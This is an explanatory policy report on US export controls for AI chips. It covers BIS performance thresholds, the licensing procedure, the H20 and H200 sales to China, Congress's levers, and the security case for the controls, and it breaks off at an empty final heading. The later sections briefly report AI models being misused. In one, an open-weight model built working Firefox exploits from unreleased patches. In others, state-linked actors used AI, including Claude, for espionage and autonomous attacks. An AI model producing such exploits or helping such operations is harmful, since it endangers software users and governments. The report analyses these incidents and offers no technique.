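# Congress, AI Chip Export Controls and Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Computing

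## How the United States controls AI chips, and what Congress can do

The United States restricts foreign sales of the specialized chips that run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship these chips to China and certain other countries. A rule that forbids sending a product or technology abroad, or requires a license for it, is called an export control. BIS has controlled AI chips based on their performance since October 2022, under authority Congress gave the executive branch in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). For years, both parties agreed that the best chips should stay out of China. The second Trump administration departed from that view in 2025 and began to approve some sales. Members of both parties have since written bills to return part of the decision to Congress.

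### Chips, data centers and the cloud

AI chips perform huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's trade association, calls these chips AI accelerators (SIA, 2025). They are used for training, the heavy computation that produces a model from very large datasets, and for inference, the everyday running of the finished model for its users, as the lawyer Joe Khawam describes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

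A data center is a building full of these chips, with the electricity, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work as one machine. A cloud service rents that machine to customers, who send data and instructions over a network and receive the results while the chips stay where they are. A company in Shanghai can therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. Regulators call this remote access, and controls on shipments alone do not restrict it.

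Computing power is nonetheless easier to regulate than software. A trained model is a file of numbers, called "weights," that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. A chip is a physical object with a maker, a buyer and a serial number. It is in one place at a time, and a second chip costs as much as the first. Very few companies can make one. According to Khawam, US firms control the design, partners such as TSMC in Taiwan control the manufacturing, and US, Japanese and Dutch firms control the production of chipmaking equipment. A government that can regulate those few companies can control the supply of chips. Software has no comparable bottleneck, and once a developer has published a model's weights, licensing can no longer restrict who gets them.

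This advantage is only partial, because chips are small enough to smuggle and buyers can resell them. Moving a lawfully sold chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it is called diversion. Much of what Congress has proposed since 2025 concerns diversion or remote access.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS determines which chips require a license mainly by two numbers, which it defines in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalog of controlled goods. The text below comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

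Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps (D = A × B + C) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet figure by the bit length, which is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, their results are added together. Speeds that a chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data do not count.

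Performance density relates that power to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the applicable area covers the logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors.

Take an imaginary chip with a datasheet speed of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, on 750 square millimeters of silicon. Its TPP is 600 × 8 = 4,800, and the 16-bit figure gives the same result, 300 × 16 = 4,800. Its performance density is 4,800 ÷ 750 = 6.4. Entry 3A090 catches a data-center chip that meets any row of this table:

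| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The imaginary chip meets both a.1 and a.2. Suppose its designer disables about half of it, leaving it able to perform 290 trillion 8-bit operations per second on the same silicon. TPP falls to 2,320 and density to about 3.1. The TPP is now just too low for b.1 and the density just too low for b.2, so the chip falls outside all four rows with 48 percent of its original processing power.

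The density test is meant to cover small chips. A 300-square-millimeter die with a TPP of 1,800 is far below the main threshold, but its density is 6, so a.2 applies. Without a.2, a seller could offer many small, efficient chips in place of one large one, and the buyer could wire them together.

Neither number measures how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory (its memory bandwidth), which matters a great deal for inference. A designer can cut TPP without changing the memory. BIS has since also used memory bandwidth as a criterion in some of its licensing rules, and a separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

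### From application to license

The exporter first classifies the product. Most goods need no license, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that in practice the government controls only a small percentage of US technology exports to China. A chip above the thresholds falls under 3A090, and a computer or server built around such a chip falls under a companion entry, 4A090, so exporters cannot avoid the control by installing the chip in a larger machine.

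Whether these chips need a license also depends on their destination. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they have needed one since November 19, 2026 for three groups of countries, one of which is the group under a US arms embargo and includes China. They also need a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files reports. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls extend to goods made abroad with US technology, so BIS can require a license for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to a third country.

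The exporter must also check who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and individuals whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, and sales to them require a separate license.

The application then goes to BIS. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the steps and deadlines that follow. BIS has nine days to grant the application, deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may review any application they choose. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must cite a legal basis for a denial. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection.

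When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee, chosen by the secretary of commerce, decides within 14 days. A department that dislikes the result has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal, to a board of cabinet secretaries, has the same time limits, and a board member then has five days to appeal to the president. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process, though requests for information can pause that period and the president has no deadline. Commerce chairs every level below the president, and Congress has no role in the process.

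Licensing decisions depend heavily on the review policy that BIS has announced for the product and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials deny the application unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. BIS clarified in 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room to consider and approve individual cases. BIS can also replace the presumption on its own, as it did in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200 when the destination is China. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is no longer the presumption.

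A license usually comes with conditions. Under the January 2026 policy, these include tests by an independent US laboratory before shipment and checks by the buyer on who uses the chips remotely. If BIS refuses a license, it must give its reasons and say what changes might lead it to reconsider. One ground for appeal is foreign availability, meaning that the customer could easily get enough of a comparable product from a non-US source.

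Enforcement relies on inspections and penalties. BIS agents and embassy staff can check a buyer before BIS grants a license and visit again after delivery. As of 2021, BIS had export control officers in seven foreign countries, according to the Congressional Research Service. A criminal violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. These penalties can come years after the violation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, sold its tools to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in July 2025, ten years after BIS had put the university on the Entity List. According to the same report, BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China,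 and a company's liability depends on what it knew about the end use. This makes it hard to prosecute an exporter that asks few questions.

### The controls from 2022 to mid-2025

Before 2022, the government mostly targeted particular companies. The first Trump administration put the Chinese technology firm Huawei and others on the Entity List, and in 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that any manufacturer made for Huawei with US technology or equipment.

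The October 2022 rule targeted the technology instead and applied to all of China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three purposes for the rule. It was meant to cut China off from advanced AI chips, stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and reduce the cost to US companies by letting them keep selling less advanced chips. Allowing those sales gave companies a strong incentive to design chips just below the limit.

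Nvidia has repeatedly responded to export controls by designing new chips for China. After the 2022 rule restricted its A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia offered China the A800 and H800, which differed in having slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second, down from 600). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI language model. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 around total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, including the H20, a cut-down H100 with strong memory that makes it suitable for inference. The government's decisions on the H20 in 2025 started the current dispute with Congress.

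The 2022 BIS rule left an obvious gap, but chipmakers can respond to any numerical threshold by designing chips that fall just below it. A regulator can update its rules faster when new chips appear, or ban sales by some criterion other than performance. Several bills in Congress attempt one or the other.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025, which divided the world's countries into three tiers. The Congressional Research Service describes the top tier as the United States and 18 partner countries, with no license requirement. Most countries were in the second tier, where the rule limited how much computing power each company could send to each country and offered easier terms to data centers that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea were in the third tier, where license applications faced a presumption of denial.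 The rule also required licenses for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the developer had kept the weights private.

The rule was never enforced. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the offense to dozens of countries placed in the second tier, and promised a replacement. A draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world reached interagency review, but Commerce withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The formal repeal came eighteen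 months after the announcement, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026 and removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights.

For a year and a half, U.S. regulations contained a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the responsible agency had publicly promised not to enforce. Congress had voted for neither the system nor its suspension.

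### What the Constitution gives Congress

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations," which includes control over exports. Presidents license exports of civilian goods under authority Congress has given them by statute. The Constitution also bars the federal government from taxing exports, so controls have taken the form of bans and quotas.

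Congress has delegated the power to control exports to the president since 1940. At first it set expiry dates, so presidents had to return to Congress for renewal. From the 1970s on, Congress often let the statute lapse, and each time the president kept the controls running under emergency powers. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months, the entire system rested on a declared national emergency. ECRA ended that by giving the executive branch a statute that, as the Congressional Research Service notes, has no expiration date, unlike its predecessors. This gave exporters and BIS a firmer legal footing, but Congress lost the leverage that came with renewal. ECRA also lets BIS change its rules without the advance notice and public comment required of most federal agencies. A president can therefore loosen chip controls in a day, while Congress would have to pass a law to block the change.

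It has several ways to go about that, and some ways to apply pressure without it.

Congress can write export controls into law, and BIS must then follow them. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1999, Congress responded to worries about transfers to China by reclassifying commercial satellites as defense articles and moving control of them from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which had stricter controls. Congress can also require BIS to provide information, as in Public Law 119-34, which requires annual reports on its licenses and end-use checks.

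The **National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)** sets defense policy and authorizes military spending each year. Congress has passed it every year for decades, so members attach loosely related or unrelated measures to it, and a president who dislikes one of them must either accept it or veto the whole bill. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. But when the House and Senate negotiate the final text, they can drop a provision without a separate vote. Khawam describes how the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025 but was dropped from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

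**Appropriations.** Congress sets BIS's annual budget. Lawmakers can pay for more inspectors or forbid the agency to spend money on a particular policy. A spending ban lasts only as long as the funding law that contains it.

**Hearings, subpoenas and audits.** Committees can question officials and outside experts, and can compel documents and testimony with a subpoena. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking are the main committees for export controls. In November 2025, a Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the controls on chipmaking tools. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, testified that controls on chips and the tools to make them were among the most powerful instruments the country had against China (McGuire 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). Members can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The law firm Pillsbury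 reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release that shelved the AI Diffusion Rule was legally a "rule," which could have opened it to a vote of disapproval. GAO found that the announcement was not a final action, because Commerce had only begun the repeal process.

**Resolutions of disapproval.** Some statutes require the executive branch to notify Congress of a decision and give Congress a fixed period to object by joint resolution. Arms sales have worked this way since the 1970s. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) has no such procedure for licenses to export chips to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a 2026 House bill, would create one.

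A joint resolution of disapproval must pass both chambers and then go to the president, who can be expected to veto it because his own administration made the licensing decision. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, so 34 senators are enough to preserve a license that the other 501 members of Congress oppose. Congress cannot give itself the power to block licenses by simple majority without the president, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that an act of Congress with legal force must go to the president for signature. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions on arms sales, by Khawam's count, and none has blocked a sale.

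An ordinary bill on chip exports also needs two-thirds of Congress if the president opposes it, but a statute can change the default. Under a review procedure, the sale goes ahead unless two-thirds of Congress vote to stop it. If Congress enacts an outright ban, perhaps inside a defense bill that the president does not want to veto, the sale stays illegal until a later Congress votes to allow it.

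## The decisions to sell H20 and H200 chips to China

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration first blocked sales of the H20, the main AI chip Nvidia still sold in China, then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and later approved sales of the much more powerful H200.

### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15 percent share

The H20 fell below the thresholds in entry 3A090, but on April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that exporting it to China now required a license. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, without changing its published rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter.

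The administration reversed course in July and issued the first licenses later that summer. In August, Trump confirmed that, in exchange for the licenses, Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China and AMD would do the same for its comparable chip, the MI308. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

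The 15 percent share involved very little money. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia booked no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, and its later sales under the licenses came to about $60 million. A 15 percent share of those sales would be $9 million.

By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Chinese officials were pressing local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to press reports summarized by Fortune (2025). The officials cited security concerns, after Americans had discussed building back doors and remote "kill switches" into the chips. Khawam thinks it more likely that China wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better than the H20. If so, China got a better offer within months, when the United States decided to allow sales of the H200.

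### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. On December 19, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act the same day.

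The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in an agency press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

The rule requires a chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The figures below are based on the makers' datasheets.

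| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s, approx.) | US policy toward sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Licenses since summer 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Case-by-case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case-by-case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit to cover the chips Trump had already named. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

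A chip under the ceiling gets case-by-case review only if the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies. Several of the certifications protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers. These protections resemble those in the GAIN AI Act, except that here the exporter vouches for itself.

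The volume cap applies separately to each chip model. BIS adds up the processing power of all units of a model that the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States, from the model's launch to the date of the application. Exports of that model to China and Macau may not exceed half of that total. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no US sales and so a quota of zero. Khawam cites an estimate that the cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips.

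The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user and describe the physical security at the site. It must report how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not let military users access any algorithm trained on the chips. The buyer also needs permission from BIS before it transfers the resulting model weights to anyone the application did not name.

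Before export, an independent laboratory must test a sample it picks from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The lab must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. On paper, Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia.

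The lab test can confirm what a chip is, but most of the other safeguards rely on what Chinese customers tell American sellers. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, though it has had trouble inspecting buyers in China. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges" because buyers can redirect chips once they are in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the terms before Congress in February 2026 as detailed conditions that Nvidia "must live with."

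### Whether the government may take a share

Trump imposed the 25 percent separately from the BIS rule, as a tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the rule's lab test must be done in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the country before it can send them to China, and it owes the tariff when they arrive.

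This roundabout route looks like a response to the legal problems of the H20 deal. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court reads the clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exporters that the government had called a user fee, because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and not with the exporter's use of the harbor. The H20 deal's charge of 15 percent of sales is plainly not the cost of processing a license. ECRA also bans charging any fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application.

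In 2025, the government said little in reply. Trump described the payment as a deal he had negotiated, and White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that Commerce was still working out its legality and mechanics. The government could argue that the money is a contractual payment and not a tax because Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it, but this is not very convincing when the companies could not sell without the government's permission. It could also argue that an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China is not an article "exported from any State." This is a better reading of the clause, but it does not answer ECRA's ban on fees, which has no exception for chips made abroad. Under that ban, the government would have to argue that the payment was attached to the sale and not to the license application.

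The tariff has a firmer legal basis in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security after the Commerce Department has investigated. The government's theory is that the 25 percent is an ordinary import duty, which the company owes before any export begins.

Critics have also questioned the tariff's legality, as Khawam notes, and they have some grounds. The chips enter the United States only because BIS requires it, and the tariff exempts chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses, so the charge falls largely on goods that are about to leave. Customs law normally entitles companies to a refund of duties on imports they re-export, so the tariff raises money from these sales only if the government withholds that refund. The defense based on Taiwan no longer applies, because the rule now ensures that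 the chips are exported from a US state. A court that judged the charge by its substance rather than its name, as the Supreme Court did in 1998, could well find that it is a tax on exports. But the companies with the clearest standing to sue are Nvidia and AMD, which depend on BIS for every license.

### Licenses, stockpiles and Beijing's limits

Nvidia received its first H200 license, for small amounts, in February 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the 3,444,160 that companies had asked to sell.

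These BIS figures are public only because Mast released them on November 19, 2026. ECRA requires Commerce to give license information to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committees on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks's office had also invoked this power, on behalf of Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, to demand records on the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history.

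The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The four companies accounted for 31 percent of the chips approved (272,000 of 879,868), but BIS had marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped." Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The list does not itself prohibit chip sales, and BIS applies its own definition of a military user.

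In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to the mainland or Hong Kong despite US approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government had told companies in December to pause their orders, then let chips in slowly under its own import licenses. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company had to keep most of its US-approved chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

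*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, gives the most detailed account of Beijing's limits, though nearly all its figures are estimates from unnamed people. It reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Officials had indicated that they might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. Demand was still strong, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

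The same story put the stockpile in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and less than $1 billion worth in the quarter before. Combined, those sales would come to less than $6,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either the estimate is much too high, or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold. That $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. A 25 percent tariff on it would be roughly $600 million, if the customs value was close to the sale price.

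Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, while the chip sales were still pending. Senate Democrats used the visit to demand votes on chip bills attached to the annual defense bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, at a news conference on September 23, called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls." Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table." White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow abroad freely and that Trump's export controls were the most rigorous in modern history. The Biden administration had allowed sales of some chips to China, including the H20 but not the H200.

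Nvidia itself stopped the shipments, at least temporarily. On November 17, Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. US policy had not changed, and two days later the Commerce Department still cited the January rule as the basis for its H200 licensing.

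## Whether chip controls protect US national security

The national-security case for chip controls depends on three claims: more computing power produces better AI; better AI gives a country an advantage in war, intelligence and cyber operations; and China cannot soon make the chips that the United States withholds. If any of these is false, the controls cost American companies money and add little to US security. David Sacks and Nvidia have argued for selling the chips. Their argument is mostly about the long run: withholding chips, they say, will push China into building an industry that no longer needs the United States.

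### Does more computing power give better AI?

McGuire, who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computation used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that OpenAI used about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 and that a leading model may need millions by 2030. McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and that chips are the one ingredient Washington can still withhold.

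Chinese developers describe the same shortage. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, and blamed the lack of chips. Companies that want import permits have a reason to complain of a shortage, but their complaints are consistent and fit outside measurements. Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models. In a newer Epoch AI count, published in *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) group computing power by location instead of ownership. They find that 72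 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Chinese models are a few months behind, though they would be far behind if computing power alone determined quality. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag of each leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so a single figure means little without its date. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag since January 2026 has been four months.

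Cyber tests show a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch's cyber index, where it is the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Part of any cyber lag may be deliberate. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so the company may hold a more dangerous version than outsiders can test.

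These lags can't show whether the controls work, because nobody can observe the same companies with unlimited chips. Both sides still read the lags as the effect of the controls, but a short lag can mean either that the controls have failed or that Chinese developers would be ahead without them. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Something besides export controls must therefore account for much of a developer's distance from the frontier. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring several years of progress with one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is suited to the models of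 its time.

A better reason to think that computing power matters despite the short lag is that running a benchmark takes only a few copies of a model, while serving a country's businesses or running large numbers of software agents takes a great many. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but held that the total stock of chips would still give the United States an economic and strategic lead. The forecast slightly overestimated Chinese models, but the distinction between model performance and total computing power is sound. The controls could limit how widely China can use its best model even if they have little effect on that model's test scores.

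### Distillation as a rival explanation

One simple explanation for how developers with few chips keep up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In this account, American companies use the computing power needed to work out how to solve a problem, and their competitors learn from the answers. If distillation explains most of China's progress, chip controls don't block the main way its developers keep up, and Congress would do better to look at who can query American models.

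The evidence is mostly about timing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defenses against distillation, and Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) concedes that the lull looked like an admission that they had relied on distillation. He presents Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 24, as the clearest counterexample because it improved after the defenses were strengthened. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, attributes the improvement in its previous model, Kimi K3, to new architecture.

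Neither piece of evidence is strong. A two-month gap between flagship models can be an accident of release schedules. Maier describes the counterexample, K3.1 Pro, as the same base model as K3 with different later training, so it would keep whatever K3 had learned from American models. Maier also reports that Moonshot said it used substantially more computing power on the new version's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives scores. That supports the first link of the chain, but the statement comes from a launch announcement, and Moonshot reworked its training software at the same time.

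Chips still matter to a company that relies on distillation, because it needs computing power to train on copied answers and can copy only what someone else has already built. Distillation could explain a lag that stays short but never closes. How much of China's progress it explains is not publicly known. In June 2026, Delegate James Moylan of Guam proposed requiring the Commerce Department to report yearly on unauthorized distillation, on the chips behind each major Chinese model, and on how the Chinese military uses those models (Moylan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

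### Does better AI give a military and cyber advantage?

Chinese policy makes it hard to sell chips only to civilian users. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, the state steers civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. The worry is that the military may use chips that stay in a civilian data center, such as one run by Tencent.

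The Chinese military's interest in American processors predates the current AI boom. The National University of Defense Technology, the military university that later bought Cadence's software, built its Tianhe supercomputers with Intel processors and, in one case, Nvidia GPUs. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2015 because it believed the machines supported work on nuclear explosives. The public evidence on the H200 concerns its buyers. Egan and Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the military, as Khawam reports, and several are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. These ties show how the military could obtain H200s, but not that it has used them or that a particular weapon or intelligence system depends on them.

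The number of chips a military needs also matters. An army may need thousands to guide drones or sort satellite images. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data to put the value of chips smuggled through Malaysia at about $3 billion, and no control will stop a few thousand chips when smuggling happens on that scale. Controls on hundreds of thousands of chips affect whether China can train and run the most capable general models, which is a larger and less certain question.

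The evidence is best for cyber operations. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. It presents this as reported rather than proven, and Booz Allen is a defense contractor that urges more spending on such tools.

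Better AI helps attackers, but GLM-5.3 did this while trailing the best closed models by six months or more, which suggests that slowing China's AI progress does not keep its models harmless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cyber agencies of the "Five Eyes" (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have concluded that governments can no longer confine these abilities to benign users. Attackers also do not always need a Chinese model. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's own model, Claude. A lead can still give defenders time to find and fix flaws with better models before attackers' models are good enough to exploit them, provided defenders use those months to do so.

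### Can China fill the gap?

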